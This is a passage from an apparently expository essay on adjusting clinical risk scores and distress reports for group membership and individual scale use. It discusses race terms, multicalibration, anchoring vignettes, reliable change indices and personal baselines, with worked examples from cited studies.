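Mistaken reports, chance or some other difference between the groups must therefore account for much of the result. Zink and colleagues accepted that other effects might contribute, but called underreporting "an important and robust contributor". The pattern held up in their checks, which included treating "don't know" as a separate answer and using other sources for the cancer diagnoses. They attributed the higher odds among Black participants with no reported family history to several causes, including poorer access to screening and care. So the shift in their model probably corrects more for a real difference in risk than for bad records.

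The cause matters less for predicting cancer. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues that an input needs only a statistical association with the outcome to be useful for prediction. Zink and colleagues could measure that association because they knew who had developed cancer.

### Calibration in groups and in smaller subgroups

The race-adjusted model's main advantage was better calibration within groups. In a well-calibrated model, about 2 per cent of the participants with a predicted risk of 2 per cent should develop cancer, whichever racial group they belong to. Models that leave out group membership often lose this calibration. In simulations, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) found that such models were miscalibrated for subgroups whenever group membership carried information that the other inputs lacked.

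But a model can be perfectly calibrated within groups and still be useless for individuals. If it gave every Black participant a risk of 1.5 per cent and every white participant 1.3 per cent, it would be right on average in both groups, but a heavy smoker of 70 would get the same risk as a healthy 40-year-old of the same race. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that someone could discriminate by giving everyone in a group the group's average, which hides the members who differ from it.

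Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration in a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap. One woman might belong to the subgroups of Black participants, smokers, women over 60, and Black women over 60 who smoke, and the predictions have to be right on average in each. Their algorithm looks for a subgroup and a level of predicted risk where the predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. They proved that this doesn't have to make the predictions less accurate overall.

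The method can protect only fairly large subgroups that the data can identify. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues noted that protecting every conceivable subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions. For example, if nothing in the data distinguishes the reticent father from the frank one who also scores 9, they belong to all the same subgroups, so even a multicalibrated model gives them the same estimate.

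In the first section, two equally distressed people got different estimates because their groups had different averages, even though the estimates were calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain every day for ten days in one city and 20 per cent in another. It rains on eight of the ten days in the first city and two in the second. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the sunny days in the first city are given a much higher chance of rain than those in the second. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did not think such a difference was necessarily a sign of discrimination, because nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance.

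### Groups that get worse predictions

A group term can improve predictions overall but make them worse for some of the groups that supply the information. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 101 people. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that ignores age and sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. Adding points for being young and for being female lets the model identify all 50 cases, but young women get both sets of points, so it wrongly flags all 24 of them, whereas the simpler model classified them all correctly. Total errors fall from 50 to 24.

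One proposed test has two conditions. Each group's predictions should be at least as accurate as those of a model trained without the group information, and at least as accurate as those its members would get by claiming to belong to another group. If a model fails either condition for a group, members of that group would get better predictions by withholding their membership or lying about it.

Models often fail this test. In data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex cut the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent but raised the rate for women over 60 from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent. The most common way of adding group information to a clinical model gave at least one group significantly more errors than necessary in four of six medical data sets. Suriyakumar and colleagues also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding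 race and sex reduced the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The simplest repair is to use the model without group information for any group whose outcomes it predicts more accurately.

By this standard the colorectal cancer model does fairly well, since it ranked risk slightly better among Black participants and no worse among white participants. But Black participants could gain as a whole while a subgroup, such as Black men under 50, loses. The smaller the subgroup, the harder this is to check, and *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) argues that in some settings no statistical test can establish whether each group gains.

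Suriyakumar and colleagues also warned that passing the test does not guarantee that an individual benefits. For example, the group in the first section that underreports distress by 2 points would meet the first condition because adding 2 points reduces its average error, but about 37 per cent of its members would get a worse estimate.

### Better records and substitutes for race

An obvious reply to Zink and colleagues is that doctors should fix the records. An earlier version of their study, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023), recommended better data collection, either alongside a race term or in place of one. Race is only a rough guide to who has a poor record. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* notes that questions about family history can also put recent immigrants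 at a disadvantage. A white adoptee may know nothing about her parents' health, while a Black patient may have nursed two brothers through cancer. A clinician could ask each of them how much they know about their relatives' health, a form of individual calibration. This wouldn't identify every poor record, because people can be confidently wrong about their families, and separating out the "don't know" answers didn't remove the racial difference in this cohort.

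Another reply is to replace race with what it stands for, such as access to care, and this has worked for some scores. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean used to give Black and Hispanic women a 15 to 18 per cent lower chance of success than white women. Its 2021 version replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well. But in the colorectal cancer data, the difference in how well family history predicted cancer persisted after the researchers accounted for education, income and health insurance.

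A race term and its usual substitute, a deprivation index for the patient's postal area, can both mislead about individuals because both rely on group averages. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) gives this fault in the index as one reason to keep a race term. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that administrative databases are more likely to misstate race for non-white patients, so a score may not apply the race term to some of the people it is meant to help.

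Patients don't necessarily prefer the substitutes either. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, described in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), 75.3 per cent were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a medical calculator and only 47.1 per cent with a postal code. Between 22 and 43 per cent, depending on the calculator, didn't see themselves in the racial categories offered. Doctors can also dislike asking about race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of a visit in order to calculate the risk of heart disease.

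The harm from dropping race from a risk score depends on the decision the score informs. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared scores with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Without race, the predictions were clearly miscalibrated for some groups, yet at least 95 per cent of people got the same recommendation either way. Most of the rest had a risk near the cut-off, where an intervention does about as much harm as good, so a wrong recommendation did them little harm.

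Race mattered more when treatment was scarce. In a hypothetical case where only the quarter of patients at highest risk could have statins, using race raised the number of appropriate treatments per 10,000 Black patients by about 80, from about 533. Coots and colleagues assumed that the scores with race were accurate, which favours those scores. But their result fits the decisions of medical societies reasonably well. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, by May 2026 societies had removed race from scores for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and birth after a caesarean, while two had kept it in scores for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it reduced accuracy too much for underserved groups.

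### Why distress is harder to correct than a cancer risk

The cancer study supports one part of the case for group adjustment. The same answer can mean different things in different groups, and a rule that ignores this can leave people without help. But Zink and colleagues' method of finding the right correction is harder to apply to distress scores, because clinics usually have no comparable outcome data to check their adjustments against. The study used the later diagnoses of 77,836 people to determine the size and direction of both race terms, so the researchers didn't have to know why Black participants' risk was higher or how many relatives were missing from the records.

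The usual substitute is a diagnostic interview, but men who understate their distress on a questionnaire may also understate it to an interviewer. A model trained to predict the interviewer's diagnoses would then learn not to adjust their low scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call this kind of problem label bias. Their example is a model that predicts health care spending as a stand-in for need, and so underestimates the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

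Cancer diagnoses are an imperfect check on a risk score too. Doctors may miss cancers in people who rarely seek care, and screening can prevent some of the cancers that a score predicts. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that when a prediction leads to effective treatment, an accurate model will appear to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, if a follow-up call relieves someone's distress, the score that prompted the call would look like a false alarm.

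Lung function tests are a closer parallel to distress. Doctors compare how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected if the patient were healthy, which nobody can observe in someone who is ill. Black Americans have lower average readings than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Older equations treated this gap as normal, and a newer one averages across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the newer equation in effect attributes 62 per cent of the gap between Black and white adults to harmful conditions such as pollution, while a direct estimate was 26 per cent. Dropping race therefore still left an assumption about what causes the gap. The same is true of ignoring group membership when reading distress reports, which in the first section's example meant assuming that underreporting explained a fifth of the gap.

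Researchers have tried to choose between lung-function equations by checking which one better predicts later illness and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi showed how this can mislead by testing a deliberately absurd equation that expects the same reading from everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. It correctly ranked people by their risk of dying within ten years 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the race-averaged equation and 60 per cent for the race-specific one. This is probably because lungs weaken with age, so a reading not adjusted for age partly reflects how old someone is. A correction to distress scores could similarly predict hospital visits better because it reflects age or access to care, without bringing anyone's score closer to what they feel.

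## Calibration questions that measure how one person uses a scale

Researchers who can't check a distress report directly can still learn how a person uses a rating scale by asking a calibration question, which has the same true answer for everybody. Suppose everyone rates the darkness of the same grey circle from 0 to 100, and one person answers 50 where most people answer 65. If this person also rates other things lower than most people do, their 50 for anxiety probably means more anxiety than someone else's 50.

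For the survey of American online workers mentioned in the first section, Benjamin and colleagues recruited participants in 2022 through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Their main analysis used only participants who passed strict quality checks. Each person rated 33 aspects of their life over the past year, including satisfaction and freedom from anxiety, on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

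They also answered 18 calibration questions on the same slider. Nine were visual and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region of an imaginary continent was. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime and violence, each briefly describing a situation in "your" life. The instructions told people to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same. The questions came in sets of three, with low, middle and high versions, because a single question can't measure how far apart a person places different levels.

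### One respondent's correction

Two numbers describe how a person uses the scale. The shifter is how far their ratings lie above or below other people's near the centre of the scale, which was about 60 in this sample. The stretcher is how widely they spread their ratings. Someone with a stretcher of 0.5 moves the slider half as far as the average person for the same difference in what is being rated. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that 95 per cent of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6.

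To estimate both numbers, they averaged everyone's ratings of each calibration question. They then plotted one person's ratings against these averages and fitted a straight line. The stretcher is the slope of the line, and the shifter is its height at an average rating of 60, minus 60.

Suppose three questions have average ratings of 40, 60 and 80, and one woman rates them 44, 56 and 68. Her line is:

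her rating = 20 + 0.6 × average rating

Her stretcher is 0.6 and her shifter is 56 − 60 = −4. Running the line backwards converts her reports to the scale of the average respondent:

corrected report = (report − 20) ÷ 0.6

| Her report of anxiety | Corrected report | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 30 | −8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 71 | 85 | +14 |

She understates severe anxiety and overstates mild anxiety because she keeps the slider close to the middle. A group adjustment that added 5 points would make her highest report slightly more accurate and the other two less accurate.

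Real answers don't fall exactly on a line, so even with all 18 questions, the estimate of a person's stretcher had an average standard error of 0.27. The woman's report of 71 would mean 77 if her true stretcher were 0.87, but 105, which is off the scale, if it were 0.33. Benjamin and colleagues therefore thought that correcting individuals was "unlikely to be fruitful", and used the calibration questions to correct averages and comparisons between groups.

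A more cautious individual correction would use the reliability formula from the first section to pull uncertain estimates of scale use towards the average, as the formula does with uncertain distress scores. The study's figures give an estimated stretcher a reliability of just over a half, and an estimated shifter about 0.8. If the woman had answered all 18 questions and got the same line, the formula would change her stretcher to 0.78 and her shifter to about −3. Her report of 71 would then become 78 instead of 85.

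Even if we knew exactly how she uses the scale, her answer would still contain random error. In the calibration questions, slips and similar errors had a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice the standard deviation of the shifters. If answers about anxiety contain as much random error, asking about it in several ways could improve the estimate more than correcting for scale use.

### What a group adjustment would miss

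Scale use differed between demographic groups. With other characteristics held constant, shifters were about 3.3 points higher for people who attended religious services more than once a week than for people who never went, and 1.2 points higher for married people than for others. Shifters fell by about half a point per decade of age, and men's did not differ detectably from everyone else's. Unemployed people spread their ratings more widely than full-time workers, with stretchers 0.13 higher.

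These differences are small compared with those within groups. If shifters follow a bell curve, and two people differ only in that one attends services more than once a week and the other never does, the one who never attends has the higher shifter in about 38 per cent of such pairs. All the demographic variables together explained only 7 per cent of the variance in shifters and 14 per cent of the variance in stretchers.

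The study's estimates of random error make it possible to compare group information with calibration questions. The figures below assume that the questions have average ratings near 60 and that the method's assumptions hold.

| What is known about a person | Typical error in guessing their shifter |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.9 points |
| All the demographic variables | 7.6 points |
| Answers to 2 calibration questions | 6.7 points |
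| Answers to 3 calibration questions | 6.2 points |
| Answers to 18 calibration questions | 3.7 points |

Two questions about grey circles would thus reveal more about a person's shifter than their age, income, religion, race and politics combined, though neither the questions nor the demographics reveal much. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, points out that research on scale use has mostly compared groups and understated the differences between individuals within a culturally cohesive population.

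Scale use matters more for comparing group averages, where individual habits largely cancel out. The table shows some differences Benjamin and colleagues found before and after correction, in points on the 100-point scale, with other characteristics held constant.

| | Life satisfaction, before | After | Freedom from anxiety, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married people | +9.7 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
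| Each step up in religious attendance (six levels) | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| College graduates | +2.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| Men | +0.1 | −0.6 | +5.7 | +5.2 |

Adjusting for scale use removed half of religious people's apparent advantage in anxiety and a third of married people's. It changed the comparisons of life satisfaction less. Most groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions that averaged near 70, close to the average for life satisfaction, but their ratings differed more on questions that averaged near 55, close to the average for freedom from anxiety. A group correction measured on one question can therefore be wrong for another, even when the same people answer both.

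### Anchoring vignettes and their two assumptions

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the method, called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate their own situation and the situations of people in short descriptions, usually by choosing from a few options. Suppose a man and a woman both call their own sleep problems "mild". They also rate the sleep problems of someone in a vignette who sleeps three hours a night, which he calls "mild" and she calls "severe". Their vignette ratings suggest that his problems may be worse than hers, although their self-reports are identical.

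Calibrating with vignettes works only if people rate the vignettes by the same standard they use for themselves, an assumption known as response consistency. Everyone must also understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error, an assumption King and colleagues called vignette equivalence. The economist Angus Deaton doubted vignette equivalence because people differ in empathy and may fill in unstated details from their own lives. He also proposed a test of response consistency, in which someone whose situation matches a vignette should give both the same rating.

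Benjamin and colleagues found signs that people do fill in the details of a vignette. In a follow-up survey, they asked about "other people's lives" and dropped the instruction to imagine that everything else stayed the same. Vignette ratings were still related to respondents' ratings of their own lives in almost the same way, which suggested that people were using their own circumstances without being told to. In the original survey, people's average rating of their own lives correlated at 0.39 with their average vignette rating but only 0.12 with their average visual rating. Some of the difference may arise because people read their own lives into the vignettes.

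This method could harmfully distort reports of distress. A depressed man who imagines having a poor memory, with the rest of his life unchanged, may rate that life very low because he would still be depressed in it. The method would attribute some of his low rating to a habit of giving low numbers and raise the estimate of his wellbeing, which would then understate his depression.

Political scientists have run into the same problem with a related method, which treats differences in how people rate the same politicians as differences in scale use. In *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, Jessee (2021) found that the gaps between ideological groups came from differing perceptions of the politicians rather than differing use of the scale.

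A grey circle has no unstated details, although people's screens and eyesight vary. But visual questions depend more on response consistency, because they help only if someone who rates circles low also rates their own feelings low. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different topics. If a person uses the scale differently for anxiety, questions about circles won't correct for that.

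### The 2025 evaluations and the revised study

Two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, evaluated the paper in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both praised it highly. Kaiser doubted whether any one question could satisfy both response consistency and common understanding, since vignettes about wellbeing are better for the first and visual questions for the second. He wanted a comparison with HOPIT, the standard statistical model for anchoring vignettes, and tests in other countries and in traditional surveys. He thought the most important result was how little the correction changed the comparisons of life satisfaction, which he considered good news for the field if it held up.

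Prati's main concern was the burden of adding calibration questions to surveys. Most surveys have room for two or three at best, and he thought it unclear how well the correction would work with so few. He suspected that this burden was one reason anchoring vignettes had not come into large-scale use in 20 years. In reply, Benjamin and colleagues promised to consider how few questions would be enough.

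They have since collected data from about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel, using three vignettes about life satisfaction and three visual questions. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) gives the results Benjamin presented in March 2026. Correcting with the life-satisfaction vignettes made the association between income and life satisfaction 62 per cent stronger and widened the gap for unemployed people from 5.8 to 7.2 points. In the earlier study, the correction had left the income association unchanged. Kaiser's reassuring finding may therefore not hold when the calibration questions concern the same topic as the report.

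The stronger income association means that richer people gave the same vignettes lower ratings. If this is a difference in scale use, unadjusted reports understate the gap between rich and poor people's lives. But a modest life may also look worse to a rich person than to someone who lives it, in which case the correction exaggerates the gap. Filling in details from one's own life would have the opposite effect, because a rich person would imagine a more comfortable version of the life described. At the workshop, Benjamin argued that filling in details does not invalidate the method unless people ignore the vignette altogether.

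The best evidence that the correction works comes from height and weight. In the first study, respondents rated their height on the 100-point scale and also gave it in feet and inches. After correction, the relationship between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the equivalent figure for weight rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of this improvement comes from allowing for random error, not from correcting scale use. In the newer data, the correlations rose from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight. Kaiser considered this strong evidence that the correction improves subjective measurement. It is weaker evidence that the correction works for distress, which people have more reason to hide than their height.

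### Reticence and lowered expectations

Calibration questions measure how someone turns a judgement into a number, so they can't reveal a judgement the person keeps private. The reticent father who scores 9 on a depression questionnaire has no reason to understate how dark a circle is or how sad a stranger is. His calibration ratings may match the frank father's exactly, in which case the method would leave both men's depression scores unchanged. For the same reason, the finding that men have much the same shifters as everyone else doesn't show that men are equally open about anxiety.

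The method can also miss someone whose expectations have fallen. A woman who has lived for years with untreated back pain, and now regards it as ordinary, may use the whole scale in the usual way and still report little harm. A vignette about a stranger with the same pain would help only if she judged the stranger by the same lowered standard. If she thinks the stranger needs a doctor but she does not, response consistency fails and her own report stays too low. If she has adapted so far that she feels less distress, no calibration question will reveal her deprivation.

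### Asking someone in distress

The questions are also harder to justify in a clinic than in a paid survey. Benjamin and colleagues' full survey took a median of 36 minutes, and nearly two-fifths of those who had answered the main demographic questions failed the quality checks. Depression often impairs concentration, so depressed people may find it especially hard to answer carefully. A vignette about violence could upset someone who has experienced it. Someone who has just said they feel suicidal could reasonably take a question about a grey circle as a sign that nobody was listening.

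A clinic could ask the calibration questions at a calmer time and keep the answers, but they would go out of date. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89 per cent of the variance in stretchers persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variance in shifters did. Major events may change scale use further. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found particularly strong effects from unemployment and widowhood in British data. An old calibration may therefore be least reliable when a person's distress has changed most.

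The correction was also designed for a continuous slider. Each item on the Edinburgh scale offers only four answers, and a written message has no number to correct. Survey researchers can still use a few calibration questions to improve comparisons between groups. A clinician with time for two more questions would usually learn more by asking how the person is sleeping and whether they feel safe.

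## A person's own past reports as the baseline

A clinic that has seen someone before knows something about how that person reports distress. The two fathers both score 9 on the Edinburgh scale. If the reticent one scored about 3 in earlier months and the frank one about 8, a 9 is a sharp rise for the first and an ordinary result for the second. Neither a lower cut-off for fathers nor calibration questions can distinguish these men.

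Past reports can do this because a stable habit cancels out when a clinician subtracts one report from another. In the first section's model, if neither the group's tendency nor the personal tendency has changed between two reports, then:

later report − earlier report = change in true distress + change in noise

The clinician doesn't need to know whether men underreport, or how this man differs from other men.

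### Measuring a change

The simplest method is to subtract the person's usual level and divide by their usual spread, the standard deviation of their past reports:

standardised change = (report − usual level) ÷ usual spread

If both fathers' scores usually vary with a standard deviation of 2, a 9 is 3 standard deviations above normal for the reticent father and 0.5 for the frank one. Dividing a change by the person's usual spread also helps with people who use only a narrow part of the scale, because their changes and their spread shrink by the same factor. But someone whose mood is steady will also have a small spread, so a minor upset may look like an emergency. The spread is hard to estimate from a short history, and an estimate from four reports is typically wrong by about 40 per cent.

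Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used measurement error from a larger sample instead. They wanted to know whether an individual patient had changed during psychotherapy by more than an imprecise questionnaire would produce by chance. For a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, a rise of 6 points gives:

standard error of one score = 5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2

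standard error of a difference = √2 × 2 = 2.83

reliable change index = 6 ÷ 2.83 = 2.12

If nothing had really changed, the index would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5 per cent of the time. The reticent father's rise from 3 to 9 passes this test, but the frank father's rise from 8 to 9, with an index of 0.35, does not.

*The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine* notes that researchers disagree about which measure of reliability belongs in the formula. Retesting does not detect a person's stable habit of understating distress, but that does no harm here because subtracting one of the person's scores from another removes the effect of the habit.

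The index compares people with their own past reports, but Helmich (2024) points out in *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* that its error term comes from differences between people, so everyone has to pass the same threshold. If a poor translation lowers reliability to 0.5 in one language, a 6-point rise there gives an index of only 1.2, and a clinic that still assumes a reliability of 0.84 will raise too many false alarms. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Someone who reports every week and whose distress never changes will still show a "reliable" worsening about 1.3 times a year, because 2.5 per cent of 52 comparisons exceed the threshold by chance.

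Comparing each report only with the previous one can also miss a large change that happens gradually. Helmich describes a patient whose score falls by 12, 9 and 11 points in successive weeks. With a threshold of 15, none of these changes counts, although the total is 32. A steady deterioration could be missed in the same way. Helmich's solution is to test changes over longer periods as well, with higher thresholds so that only fairly abrupt changes count. On one depression questionnaire, the thresholds are 13 points over one week, 19 over two and 25 over three.

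### The first few reports

A new patient has no usual level, so the clinician has to start from other people's scores and move towards the patient's own average as reports accumulate. The best weight to put on that average is:

weight = n ÷ (n + occasion variance ÷ between-person variance)

Here n is the number of past reports, the occasion variance measures how much a person's reports vary around that person's usual level, and the between-person variance measures how much usual levels differ between people. This is the reliability formula again, applied to an average of n reports. If the occasion variance is 16 and the between-person variance is 9, the weight is 0.36 after one report, 0.74 after five and 0.92 after twenty. For a patient whose only report is 4, in a population with an average of 10, the estimated usual level is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.8.

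The clinician could start from the average of the patient's demographic group instead. If that average is 8, the estimate after one report is 1.3 points lower, so a rise in the next report will look 1.3 points larger. Starting from the group average is in effect a group adjustment, which shrinks to 0.5 points after five reports and 0.2 after twenty.

A clinic can also test this adjustment, unlike most group adjustments. The clinic estimates the patient's usual report, not their usual distress, so it can check the estimate against later reports. The table shows how much accuracy the group average would add if group membership explained a tenth of the differences in people's usual levels.

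| Past reports | Weight on own average | Typical error, starting from the general population | Typical error, starting from the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 points | 2.85 points |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.40 points | 2.32 points |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.54 points | 1.51 points |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.86 points | 0.85 points |

One past report improves the estimate of a person's baseline four times as much as knowing their group does. After five reports, knowing the group adds almost nothing. Starting from the general population therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and it avoids giving people from a group with widespread hardship a high baseline that makes their distress look normal.

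In *Dynamic learning of individual-level suicidal ideation trajectories to enhance mental health care*, Varidel, Hickie and colleagues (2024) took this approach with 585 patients who reported suicidal thoughts through a digital service. Their model started from the whole patient population and updated each person's predicted range with every report. Among the 55 patients with at least ten reports, the model fitted much better when it let people differ in how much their thoughts fluctuated. Age and sex had no clear relation to this fluctuation, so a demographic starting point would have done little to predict it.

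A short history can be enough if reports are frequent. In a study of 84 people with bipolar disorder, summarised in *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders*, a model could predict later mood scores from four days of self-assessments when it also drew on the other patients' data. A model can also draw on people whose data resemble the new user's, whatever their demographic group. *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (2026) lists several such methods.

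### Personal and group models compared

Findings about a group may not hold for the individuals in it. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example about typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they are more practised, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

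The researchers looked for similar discrepancies in six earlier studies with many measurements per person. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had depression or an anxiety disorder, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Across people at the same moment, depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71. Within each person over time, the correlation averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so in some people the two barely rose and fell together.

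The paper is best known for finding that such correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. The variation between individuals is better evidence than that ratio, because the "groups" were the same people at different moments and could hardly differ except by chance. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 between individuals, a third of what the paper reports. But group findings don't always fail, since in four of the nine comparisons the average correlation within people was close to the one between people.

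Later studies tested whether personal models predict distress better than group models. A group model in these studies is usually one model for everybody in the study, so its poor performance isn't direct evidence against demographic norms. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students in Los Angeles with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. They used the first 70 per cent of each student's depression scores, together with phone data on sleep, movement and social contact, to predict the rest. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, asked 24 students in Colorado to rate their mood and stress once a day for up to a year, and predicted the ratings from similar phone data. The table gives the share of the variation in scores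 that each kind of model accounted for. The ranges for the first study cover different ways of filling the gaps between depression scores, and those for the second cover five ratings.

| Model | Los Angeles, 183 students | Colorado, 24 students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model for everyone | Under 5% | 14–38% |
| Each person's own average, without phone data | – | 17–50% |
| One model for everyone plus each person's own average | 30–46% | 18–49% |
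| A separate model for each person | 37–66% | 22–54% |

Much of the benefit of personal models in both studies came from knowing each person's usual level. In Colorado, adding phone data made hardly any difference. The separate models there also did worse than guessing the average when Phanord and colleagues scored them on each test set separately. For students whose data it had not been trained on, the model for everyone accounted for between −11 and 1 per cent of the variation, which is no better than guessing.

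Balliu and colleagues had more success with separate models, partly because the phone data related to depression differently from student to student. Visiting a wider mix of places went with worse depression in some students and milder depression in others. But the 66 per cent is for scores they had smoothed into a curve, which are easier to predict. When they instead carried each score forward until the next one, the figure for separate models was 37 per cent.

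Written messages show a similar pattern. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, analysed 7,680 short texts by 97 adolescents, who also rated their negative emotions. A single model for all the adolescents accounted for 11 to 38 per cent of the variation in the pooled ratings, but on average only 6 to 11 per cent of the variation within each adolescent's ratings. Separate models for each adolescent accounted for no more of this individual variation (6 to 10 per cent), though their predictions were closer to the actual ratings. One participant felt worse when writing about family and another when writing about the past.

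A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could compare a message with the user's usual way of writing, but these results suggest it would detect many changes poorly. The researchers reported a significant correlation between predicted and actual emotion in more than 90 per cent of participants, but only after choosing the best of several models for each person, which inflates the result.

Repeated reports add information about suicidal thoughts that a fixed risk profile lacks. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* describes a study of young adults from sexual and gender minorities who answered questions twice a day for 25 days. Their daily moods and stresses predicted suicidal thoughts better than the risk factors recorded at the start did. The review *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* covers another study, in which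 a system identified 48 per cent of patients with suicidal thoughts using health records alone and 68 per cent when repeated self-reports were added.

Research on pain also separates differences between people from changes within one person. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* compares a brain-scan model that predicts who is more sensitive to pain with two older models that predict when a person's pain rises. The brain patterns they use are almost unrelated, although each model had some success at the other task.

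*PocketPPD* (2026), a study of depression after childbirth, comes closest to testing demographic information by itself. A model that used only demographics did well for people whose symptoms stayed high, scoring 0.86 (0.5 is chance). It did worse than chance for the other three groups, including both with unstable symptoms. Every model, whatever data it used, failed for people with high but unstable symptoms, so more detailed information doesn't necessarily solve the problem without a personal history.

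### How a baseline can mislead

Comparing a person's score with their own past scores measures change, not level. Someone who scores 20 out of 30 every week has a standardised change of zero. Someone who usually scores 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and now scores 6 is 3 standard deviations above their usual score. A service that responds only to change would call the second person and ignore the first. A personal baseline can hide one person's lifelong suffering, just as norms for a whole society can hide hardship that most of its members share. Steady distress isn't necessarily safer than fluctuating distress. Varidel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with persistently high suicidal thoughts may be more likely to plan an attempt, while those whose thoughts fluctuate may act more on impulse.

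The subtraction also works only if the person's reporting tendency stays the same. Kaiser and Lepinteur list possible changes in this tendency among the standard doubts about such scales, since a person's 6 out of 10 may not mean what it did a year ago. Judging by the survey of American online workers, changes in scale use over about seven weeks would typically be enough to move two reports by the same person 7.6 points apart. Differences in scale use between two people would typically move their reports 11.3 points apart, so comparing someone with their own earlier report removes only about a third of this error.

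Such drift can hide a real decline. A woman caring for a sick parent might come to regard exhaustion as normal, so that her score rises by only 2 points in a year when her distress has risen by 6. The opposite can happen in therapy, if a man learns to recognise his feelings and his scores rise although he feels no worse.

Updating the baseline keeps it current but can hide a slow deterioration. If someone's distress score rises by half a point a week and the clinic compares each report with the average of the previous eight, the difference is always 2.25 points. After 30 weeks the score is 15 points higher, yet no comparison has looked alarming. A fixed baseline from the first weeks would reveal the rise, but the older it gets, the more the person's standards for rating distress may have shifted.

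The first weeks may also make a bad baseline, because people often seek help when they are at their worst. If a man's first four reports average 22 and he then recovers to 8, a relapse to 16 is still 6 points below his baseline. Balliu and colleagues' predictions were less accurate for students whose typical scores differed more between the early and later parts of the study. A clinic can reduce this problem by starting a new baseline once the scores have settled, or by asking what a normal month was like before the crisis.

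Many people never complete enough reports to build a useful history. Half of Varidel and colleagues' patients had two reports or fewer, and only 140 of the 585 had at least five. In the Los Angeles study, participants completed 40 per cent of the expected assessments, and more than a third of those who received only online support stopped within two weeks. Among those with online support, men were less likely than women to complete the assessments in the first wave of the study but more likely in the second, so sex did not consistently predict who would drop out.

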